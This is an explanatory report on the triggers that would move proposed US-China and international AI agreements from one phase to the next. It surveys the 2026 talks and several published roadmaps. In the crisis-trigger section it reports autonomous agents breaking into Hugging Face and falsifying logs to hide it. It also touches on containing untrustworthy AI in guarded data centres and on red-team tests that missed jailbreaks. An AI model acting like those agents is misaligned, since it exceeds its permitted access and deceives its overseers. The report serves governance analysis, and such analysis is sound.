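# Triggers for moving from one phase to the next in proposed international AI agreements

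## What a phase trigger is, and where US-China cooperation stands

States compete over advanced AI but share some of its dangers. For example, an AI system built in one country may break into computers in another without being told to. Proposals for handling such dangers together are often *roadmaps*, which divide international cooperation on AI into successive phases. A *phase* is a period during which a given set of duties applies. An early phase may require little more than talks and prompt notice of serious incidents, while a late one may require states to keep their AI development within limits that other states can check. A *phase trigger* is the event, date or finding that ends one phase and starts the next.

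A *tightening trigger* starts or strengthens limits on AI, and a *loosening trigger* relaxes or ends them. For example, a treaty might ban very large training runs (the long computations in which models learn from data) as soon as some dangerous ability appears, then lift the ban once independent testers find that developers can keep systems trained at that scale under control. Drafters should know which kind of trigger a clause contains, partly because the two fail differently. AI development continues without the limit if a tightening trigger never fires, whereas a loosening trigger that never fires leaves the limit in place permanently.

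### Why the proposals come in phases

Rivals who distrust each other can still sensibly make an agreement if being cheated would do them little harm. Suppose a government gains a benefit B when both sides comply, and suffers a loss L when it complies and the other side cheats. If it puts the chance that the other side will comply at p, joining is worthwhile only when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × L, which means that p must exceed L/(L + B). Suppose the benefit is 10 units in each of two agreements. In an exchange of safety information, the government might lose 1 unit if the rival gives nothing back, so it needs just over a 9% chance that the rival will comply. Under a ceiling on AI training, it might lose 40 units if the rival secretly ignores the limit, so it needs to be more than 80% sure. This simple model leaves out a good deal, including each side's own temptation to cheat, but it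 shows how two governments could sensibly sign the first agreement and refuse the second with the same level of trust.

A phased agreement lets the two sides start with what they can already accept. A trigger also commits them in advance to a more demanding step if something changes the calculation. Better verification raises p. A dangerous advance in AI or a frightening accident raises B, because a limit that both sides keep is then worth more to each of them. Without a trigger, neither side has committed to the more demanding step, and negotiators have to start again when the need arises.

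American analysts who discussed the US-China talks with VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, in autumn 2026 reasoned similarly. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough soon but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, described a sequence that has little to do with trust. Each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could the two agree on which incidents to report to each other.

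Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the US National Security Council, is less hopeful. He granted that dialogue can serve as a confidence-building measure, a low-commitment step that lets rivals learn how each other behaves, but said the limited results of September 2026 may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, the first phase, which requires little of either side, is also the last. To agree on a trigger clause, the two sides would have to overcome their resistance to further cooperation at signing, before either has had to give anything up.

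### The four kinds of trigger

A *calendar trigger*, the easiest kind to write, fires on a fixed day or at a scheduled review conference, where the parties examine how a treaty is working and decide whether to change it. For example, an agreement might provide that on 1 January 2029 the duty to report large training runs becomes a duty to stay below a ceiling. Nobody can dispute that the day has come, but AI may by then be nothing like what the drafters foresaw. Governments can also move the date. In September 2026 the two presidents extended the US-China trade truce by two months, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

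A capability trigger instead takes effect when an AI system reaches a stated level of ability, called a *capability threshold*. An agreement can state this level as a *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of eight hours at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. For example, an agreement could impose limits once any model reaches a time horizon of one month.

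Because a model's capability is hard to measure, drafters often use the amount of computation that went into training it instead. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 of these steps per second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A *compute threshold* is a limit on training computation, set in FLOP. It is an imperfect substitute for a limit on capability, because developers learn to get more capability out of the same amount of computation.

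The highest level on the capability scale is *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A treaty to prevent ASI must set its threshold well below that level, because a trigger that fires once ASI exists would be too late to prevent it.

Other proposals make the next phase depend on *verification*, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping to an agreement. These means could include inspectors in data centres or devices that record what AI chips have been doing. *Verification readiness* is the point at which the parties judge them good enough to support a binding limit. For example, a ceiling on training might take effect sixty days after a joint technical panel certifies that its inspectors, in a trial, found every hidden training run above an agreed size. Experts for the panel could come from *AI safety institutes*,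 government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

The remaining kind of trigger is a crisis. A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could move governments to act. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A treaty could require the parties to meet within ten days of such an attack across a border, and impose stricter duties until they agree otherwise. In a somewhat similar incident during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

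Drafters should distinguish a crisis trigger from what Triolo called a notification trigger, which obliges one government to inform the other about an event. He thought an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country was a likely choice for such a trigger. A notification trigger does not otherwise change either government's duties, so it starts a new phase only if the agreement says it does.

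### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, both of which a roadmap would place in its opening phase. Their presidents met three times in 2026 as the two countries worked toward these agreements.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that the summit produced few major new deals. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and two new boards, for trade and for investment, but did not mention AI. Neither government explicitly mentioned technology competition in its summary of the meeting, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Yet within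 days Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, as South China Morning Post reported in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of China specialists at Stanford, offered one explanation of Beijing's interest. American firms could develop powerful cyber tools and deny China access to them while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed to attack, which gives China a reason to want shared practices on misuse and crisis communication. The same contributor expected China to keep racing to deploy AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead.

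Talks on AI followed in September, alongside the trade consultations that prepared for Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) counted them as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel.

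The state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, a next exchange in November 2026, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Judging by Stan's (2026) account in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the American list, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), closely matches the Chinese one on these points, and neither defines an incident. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

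That difference affects what a trigger clause would cover. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" suggests something fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the term. The Chinese foreign ministry was more reserved, saying that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to the Chinese news outlet 羊城派, in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Xinhua kept using "AI". Others in Washington use "superintelligence" in its older, technical sense. In late November, VOA quoted Representative Yassamin Ansari calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and to "ban artificial superintelligence". Making both demands makes sense only if superintelligence means something different from advanced AI. A trigger clause that mentioned "superintelligence" without defining it could cover every chatbot on the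 market under Trump's usage, or nothing yet built under the technical one.

In September, American officials also said they wanted to limit the dialogue. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News reported that Trump told reporters the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that with a lead of at least a year he was not looking to open American AI up to China. These statements make a tightening trigger hard to imagine in the near term, though Trump's language had shifted two months later.

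Bessent described the agenda for the next meeting in a New York speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". This is the closest any public remark on the dialogue comes to a phase trigger. It ties a wider agenda to growing capability, as a capability threshold would, but Bessent specified no level, no way of measuring it and no one to judge when it had been reached.

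Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

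This would go beyond what Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima understanding appeared in published summaries of that meeting, but VOA noted that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks includes the new one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would still have to settle which operations count as major. For now, the evidence for the agreement is one American official's description, partly supported by Xi's general remarks about human control.

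Trump then announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain, when they would start or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China's foreign ministry spoke of an action plan for the wider relationship, also without details or a timeline. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, who thought that this suited Beijing, whose aim had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". The article also reports that a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met.

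So far the process has moved from one scheduled meeting to the next. The May summit led to the September visit, the September lists set an exchange for November, and the presidents may meet for a fourth time in December at the G20 summit in Miami. These dates are for further talks and don't change anyone's obligations. As of late November 2026, neither government appears to have published a text naming a date, capability, verification standard or incident that would move the dialogue to a further phase.

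## What existing roadmaps name as their triggers

Researchers have published several roadmaps that go much further than the two governments have. These roadmaps state a condition for some transitions between phases, such as a level of AI capability. For other transitions, the reader has to infer the condition. For example, a phase in which inspectors test their methods presumably ends when the methods work. Many transitions have no condition at all, and the next phase is just the next item on the list.

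### A halt reached in six stages

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move AI chips into monitored buildings and restrict some kinds of research. An appendix describes six stages by which governments might get there from today's situation.

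In Stage One, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Their governments also start tracking chips and researching verification. Stage Two adds secure channels between senior officials, a confidential yearly exchange about each side's most consequential systems, and notice before very large training runs. In Stage Three, the two countries negotiate the limits while they test ways to check what chips are doing. The treaty takes effect in Stage Four. Stage Five is a long halt, during which researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, including *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). In Stage Six, the world uses the researchers' findings to build superintelligence.

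Scher and colleagues state no condition for any of the five moves between these stages, though a reader can infer two. Stage Four presumably begins once the negotiators have a text and the Stage Three tests have gone well. That would make verification readiness the trigger, but the appendix doesn't define what counts as passing the tests. Stage Six presumably begins once researchers have solved the problems of Stage Five. For the early moves, Scher and colleagues say only that they expect each stage to reinforce the next.

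In their 2026 talks, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles part of Stage Two. But the AI items on their September lists don't include a pledge about cyberattacks, which belongs in Stage One. So nobody can say which stage the two countries are in, and neither could accuse the other of holding up the next one.

Scher and colleagues call the six stages "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", so it would be unfair to judge them as a treaty clause. However, in a blog post about countries that stay outside the treaty, MIRI refers to "our recommended rollout phases". The team also seems aware that something is missing, since its list of steps governments could take now includes funding research into "trigger points" for safety measures and preparing for important AI milestones before developers reach them.

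The condition for ending the halt is a little firmer. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and "strong public buy-in". This loosening trigger is vague because it doesn't say how to measure consensus. Researchers who disagree today about how dangerous ASI would be could also go on disagreeing for a very long time. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt might last for decades.

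### A joint pause, then a rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends badly. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks governments should do instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, explains that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 in the story. The year 2040 is when the characters happen to satisfy the plan's conditions, not a calendar trigger.

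Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who wrote part of the scenario, and the unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040* describe the trigger conditions most clearly. The story begins in the late 2020s, when several alarming advances in AI convince American officials that they cannot control events while racing China, and the president proposes a joint regulatory system. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The trigger is therefore something like a series of warning shots, though neither account specifies how many it would take or how serious they would have to be.

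Both countries then declare their computing infrastructure and stop training new models. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of those existing chips. The chips go into data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Training resumes "after a long period of negotiations", under a rule that companies must publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. So the pause ends when the negotiators agree. Working verification is presumably also a condition, since the plan assumes neither country trusts the other.

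In the early 2030s, the two governments begin to raise a ceiling on AI capability, together and at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. This is the clearest capability threshold in any of these plans. The AI Futures Project thinks that up to about that level, people could keep an untrustworthy system locked inside a guarded data centre and still get useful work out of it, but it doesn't expect those precautions to hold a superintelligence. A drafter could use the same method to choose a different level, setting the threshold just below the point where a named safeguard stops working.

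The scenario then has two loosening triggers. Once governments are "very certain" that AI systems are fully aligned, they give the systems certain powers, such as the ability to block an unjustified nuclear launch. The standard for building superintelligence is stricter and requires a plan that will provably keep it aligned. The scenario reaches both points in about 2040, but Astral Codex Ten says the date was chosen for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems of 2040 thought they needed that long to be sure.

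The same post gives reasons to hurry. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. New START, for example, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might use them to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous system will eventually need too little hardware for anyone to find. These reasons favor finishing within a decade or two. Plan A therefore has a soft deadline but also requires near certainty, and the two would conflict if alignment turned out to be very hard. The scenario comes with more than a dozen supplements on implementation, where a drafter who needs an exact capability level could look.

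The AI Futures Project also discusses a rival plan, Plan S, in which frontier AI stops improving altogether. In the best version, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, developers stop first and resume once the world has had several years to think and has planned a safe path forward. The team prefers Plan A because it expects Plan S to collapse within about a decade, and because somewhat more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Someone who expects the agreement to last, or who thinks more capable systems would add more danger than help, should prefer Plan S. The two sides mainly disagree about how early the first trigger for loosening restrictions should be met.

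### Rules that begin at home

In Plan A, the international agreement comes before any serious domestic regulation. AI Futures Project's later post, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that the reverse order may be better in practice. The team wrote it a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

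The team proposes four rules, roughly in order of difficulty. The government could start with a pause, by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It could then replace the pause with minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for making AI more capable. Alternatively, it could let companies use AI in their own research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the most ambitious rule, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe (one from which humanity could never recover), and the government would keep it below a limit such as 1% a month.

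This plan names a trigger for its start. The team is confident that strict pacing should begin at roughly the *Automated Coder* milestone, when companies would rather fire all of their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. No company is likely to face the choice in this definition, so officials would have to infer from indirect evidence whether AI had reached the milestone, and companies would hold much of that evidence. The team warns that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that it has reached this one.

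Moves between the four rules depend on readiness. The pause lasts until officials have measures in place that would let training resume, and the risk limit has to wait for competent assessors. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.99^54), close to the 40% in the team's example. The risk limit may not work as a trigger in its own right, because the number would be an average of several assessors' opinions. AI Futures Project concedes that a malicious government could abuse such judgements more easily than fixed shares of computing power, and a rival government would have the same worry.

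The team's condition for moving from American to international pacing is "if feasible, the earlier the better", which is a preference and gives governments no way to judge when to move. The team is more specific about how China's behaviour should affect American rules. If China introduced similar regulation, the United States could respond in kind, and if China sped up, the United States could relax its risk limit. Few roadmaps include reciprocal triggers like this, which are attractive because each government knows that its own restraint will be met with some restraint from the other. But Washington alone would judge whether China had sped up, and it might not have long to decide, since the team estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

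*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also starts with domestic regulation of advanced AI, the first of four institutions it describes. The second, an International AI Agency, would play a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fourth is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models.

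Each institution has four or five numbered phases. The agency would grow out of the first evaluations of frontier models, then a network of AI safety institutes, then safeguards developed at international AI summits. After that, it would monitor compliance and test inspections of data centres. The chip agreement starts with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique ID, then adds random audits and on-chip security features, and finally reinforces the agency's safeguards. The joint project starts with an agreement on a pilot, runs the pilot, and uses the results to guide further investment. It then absorbs the remaining projects and, in its last phase, makes agreements with adversaries. MIRI and the AI Futures Project, by contrast, would include China from the first international step, so a trigger written for one plan could make no sense in another.

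The four "phases" in Belfield's domestic plan are more like separate tracks: pre-training risk assessments, security, data centres, and pre-release approval. Each starts with a reporting duty and becomes stricter over time. For example, a company that has to announce a training run might later have to submit a risk assessment, and later still wait for permission. Belfield expects this to happen "as AI systems become more capable and associated risks rise", which is a capability trigger but doesn't specify how capable the systems must be. Requirements can also be withdrawn, as when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the American reporting duties in January 2025.

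Belfield includes two exact conditions, although neither starts a new phase. Training runs that use more than 10^26 FLOP would receive extra scrutiny, and a country could import advanced AI chips only if the International AI Agency had certified its regulation. Anyone could check whether a country had its certificate. Countries could also qualify one at a time, so they would not all have to agree to move at once.

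### A deal made in an emergency

Another sketch from 2026 assumes that no treaty will be ready in time. In it, a president who has become deeply worried about superintelligence summons AI executives and security advisers to the White House, and a scramble of two to four weeks produces a first deal. Phase 1 is an interim arrangement that provides about three months, with strict requirements for the largest data centres and verification by spies, satellites and inspectors, while the government spends heavily on better methods. Phase 2 is a durable agreement between all countries, and Phase 3 is safe superintelligence, if people want it. The sketch is modelled on the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

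A president's decision starts the scramble, and no particular incident or test result has to come first. The three months are only an estimate of how much time the interim deal would provide, not a calendar trigger, and it is unclear what would apply afterward. The roadmap leaves the other conditions as open questions: how governments would know they had reached Phase 2, what would end the slowdown, and who would approve that.

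These are the right questions for a drafter to ask. They would be harder to answer once Phase 1 had begun, because each government would then know whether it was gaining or losing from the interim deal and would argue for whichever exit condition suited it.

### What Chinese scholars propose

Chinese scholars have also published proposals for cooperation with the United States, but they list useful steps without dividing them into phases. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects five essays for the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. The centre is well placed to know what each side might accept because it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

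Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, comes closest to proposing a sequence of steps. He wants the two countries to build on their existing agreement that humans should control nuclear weapons, and advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". They could invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. They could also extend it to other strategic weapons, though unofficial talks would first have to settle which weapons those are. For civilian AI, Sun suggests developing shared ways to classify and assess risks. He attaches no condition to any of these steps.

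Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes an incident channel that officials would use only to find out whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it and whether it is spreading. They would leave blame until later. He suggests what a first message should contain, including the affected sector, the sender's confidence about the source, and the steps taken to contain the problem. His proposal would help a drafter write the notification trigger that Triolo described, since the September lists don't define "incident". Qi says the two countries could "perhaps" share some of their testing practices "in the future".

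In one of the essays, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University points out that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. He says Chinese policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, whereas American policy treats AGI as the ultimate goal. A trigger defined as "when AGI is developed" would therefore depend on a concept that is absent from China's official plans. Defining the trigger by a list of specific tasks would avoid this problem.

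### The case against planning a next phase

The lack of triggers in the Chinese proposals may be deliberate. There are good arguments for agreeing on something modest and leaving later phases undecided, the simplest being that a planned next phase makes the present one harder to accept.

In the earlier example, a government with 10 units to gain and 1 to lose from an exchange of safety information needed to be only about 9% confident that its rival would comply. Suppose the agreement also contains an automatic trigger, with a one-in-four chance of turning the exchange into a ceiling on AI training. The gain is still 10, but the government would lose 40 if its rival cheated under the ceiling. The expected loss from cheating rises to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 40 = 10.75 units, so the government needs to be about 52% confident. The trigger is meant to secure the ceiling, but it could stop the government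 from agreeing to the exchange at all. A right to leave when the trigger fires would lower the confidence the government needs, but the trigger would then no longer commit anyone to the ceiling.

Recent American statements suggest this is a practical problem. Kratsios directed his warning about a drift toward global governance at the dialogue itself, before anyone had proposed a binding limit. An official who holds that view would have more reason to oppose the dialogue if its founding text included a later phase of limits. Sun's essay suggests similar caution on the Chinese side. He thinks verification problems and a lack of trust already hinder deeper cooperation on military AI. A trigger can set a time for overcoming these obstacles but doesn't remove them.

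A modest arrangement can also be worth having even if it never leads to a larger one. Dong Ting, another fellow at the Tsinghua centre, gives the example of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one critical message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments set up a direct link in June 1963 and used it during the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973. It settled none of their basic disputes, but in Dong's view it more than once gave leaders a few hours in which to avoid an irreversible mistake. For AI-generated disinformation, Dong similarly wants the two governments to have a few hours to consult before either responds politically to a suspicious video.

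The United States and China could also reach stricter rules without a joint trigger, by each regulating its own companies and watching what the other does. The AI Futures Project thinks that China might follow American restrictions because it also wants AI development to be safe, and that this could create an international system in practice, perhaps followed by a formal agreement. This fits Triolo's view that domestic reporting rules have to come first. Progress of this kind depends on what officials have built at home, so a date or capability level in a treaty would add little. However, either government can abandon parallel regulation overnight, and the AI Futures Project estimates that American restraint would gain at most a year or so if China did not join in.

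People who want a planned next phase reply that delay helps no one. MIRI argues that an agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because better algorithms and hardware make a secret project easier. An open-ended dialogue could therefore run smoothly for years while a verified limit became impossible. Astral Codex Ten adds the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. This is a reason to have a plan, but governments could prepare one without writing the next phase into an agreement they are signing today.

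Which side is right depends mostly on how soon AI could become dangerous enough to need binding limits. If that is decades away, governments can start with a hotline and some parallel regulation and still have plenty of time to negotiate. But if the Automated Coder milestone arrives between 2027 and 2030, as the AI Futures Project expects, there may be time for only one serious negotiation. The objections to a next phase also apply much more strongly to triggers that impose limits automatically than to lighter ones. A clause that only required the two governments to meet within 30 days of some event would make an agreement very little harder to sign.

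### How the plans compare

None of the six phased plans in the table states a checkable trigger for its next phase, though Plan A's supplements may be more exact than the published summaries. A trigger is checkable if American and Chinese officials could look at the same evidence and agree on whether it had been met. Plan A and the American pacing proposal come closest, because each names a recognisable level of AI capability, but neither includes an agreed test for that level. Belfield's paper sets exact conditions, a 10^26 FLOP threshold and a certificate for importing chips, but these apply to individual companies and countries and would not move the whole plan to its next phase.

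| Roadmap | Phases | Stated trigger | Kind of trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's six stages (Scher and colleagues) | First declarations; exchange of information; negotiation and testing; treaty in force; research during the halt; safe ASI | None | Implied: verification readiness for Stage Four, solved safety problems for Stage Six | The negotiating governments, then the treaty's Executive Council |
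| Plan A (Astral Codex Ten) | Joint pause and chip audits; rising ceiling; pause at top human level; handover of some powers; ASI | AI about as able as the most brilliant humans; near certainty that AI is aligned | Capability threshold, then a loosening trigger based on safety | The United States and China jointly |
| Plan S (*A short summary of AI 2040*) | Stop; resume | Several years of thought and a safe plan | Loosening trigger based on time and judgement | No body named |
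| American pacing (AI Futures Project) | Pause; compute shares or limits on AI used in research; risk limit; international pacing | Roughly the Automated Coder milestone, for the start only | Capability threshold, then readiness | The US government, with outside auditors |
| The scramble | Scramble; interim deal; durable deal; safe ASI | A president's decision to act | Political alarm, with a rough timetable | The US president at first, then left open |
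| Domestic regulation (Belfield) | Risk assessments; security; data centre audits; approval before release | Rising capability and risk | Capability, with no level | National governments |
| Chinese proposals (Xiao and colleagues) | None | None | None | Not applicable |

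## Criteria for judging a trigger before adopting it

Writers on AI agreements have concentrated on the limits and paid little attention to how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, tries to fill that gap with criteria for judging the conditions under which states would relax a limit. The paper covers only loosening triggers. Most of its criteria also work for tightening triggers, but their order of importance changes.

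Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. They raise the cap in steps as they meet agreed conditions. A few countries outside the agreement have some ability to develop advanced AI, and no member can switch off another member's chips. A government that broke the agreement would mainly lose its reputation.

### Four criteria and their order

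The first criterion is *accuracy*. A trigger is accurate if it is met when, and only when, the risks from AI have fallen far enough. It should stay accurate even when people try to defeat it, because AI companies would look for ways to satisfy the wording without making anything safer, and opponents of AI might try to keep the limits in place after the danger had passed.

*Verifiability* means that all members can tell whether the condition holds, using evidence they all trust. *Preservation of sovereignty* means that a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. *Precedent* means that the condition has worked in earlier treaties.

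Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. Anyone can check that five years have passed, but the date is almost no guide to risk. The success of safety research is a much better guide, but experts may disagree about whether the research has succeeded.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking depends on a guess about what members would want. He assumes they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when fear led states to accept international inspections they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. Governments this worried would give up some sovereignty, verifiability and precedent for a more accurate condition. He also assumes members expect large economic gains from AI, so lifting the limits at the right time is valuable to them. Sovereignty presumably comes second because a member that felt trapped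 could break the agreement.

Governments that feared AI less would rank the criteria differently. Kratsios' warning about global governance suggests that the US government currently values sovereignty more than accuracy.

### Seven kinds of condition

Finke then rates seven kinds of condition, including having none at all.

| Condition | How the limit would relax or end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
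|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All members consent to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | It expires unless members vote to extend it | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | A member withdraws, citing a threat to its supreme interests | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of incidents | Existing AI systems cause little harm | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
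| Global AI project | States create a joint project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Safety research and society's defences reach an agreed standard | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | A new body writes the condition after the limits begin | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Some of the ratings are debatable. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium score for accuracy, but writes that a good safety record under the limits may not show that AI would be safe without them. A low score would fit that argument better. His text also rates the precedent for having no condition as low, while his table rates it as medium. Drafters should therefore redo the ratings for their own agreement.

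Progress in preparedness is the only highly accurate condition, but someone has to define "progress". Members could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. Governments might disagree with the council about which dangers matter or how much risk to accept, and would probably resent having to follow its verdict.

The council could instead answer a narrower question, such as whether developers can prove mathematically that a capable AI system meets certain safety requirements, or whether they can explain all its outputs in concepts that people understand. A third option is to pay testers to attack the system for a fixed time and see whether it ever produces harmful material.

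The attack test is the easiest of these to carry out, but it can mislead. In a case Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on one system, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A trigger based on the testers' results would have relaxed the limits just before the system failed.

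### A five-year term and four months' notice

Finke's recommendation combines several of these conditions. The limits would begin immediately and last for five years. During that time, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

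Finke's plan borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to study ozone depletion. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts the limits first and leaves only the conditions for relaxing them to be settled later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

The agreement ends unless its members renew it, so if they are rivals, a government that wanted to be free of the limits could reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely. That would not help if the United States or China refused, since the agreement would mean little without both countries.

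A member could also withdraw at four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a facility for them. Members could lose their lead if they are still bound by the cap when the facility is ready. The fastest current plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four. Roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau have notice periods longer than four months.

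The right period depends on the cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP. About 230 Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, could do that much computation in 100 days. An outsider could probably fit them into an existing building, so even four months might be too long for a member that wanted to stay ahead.

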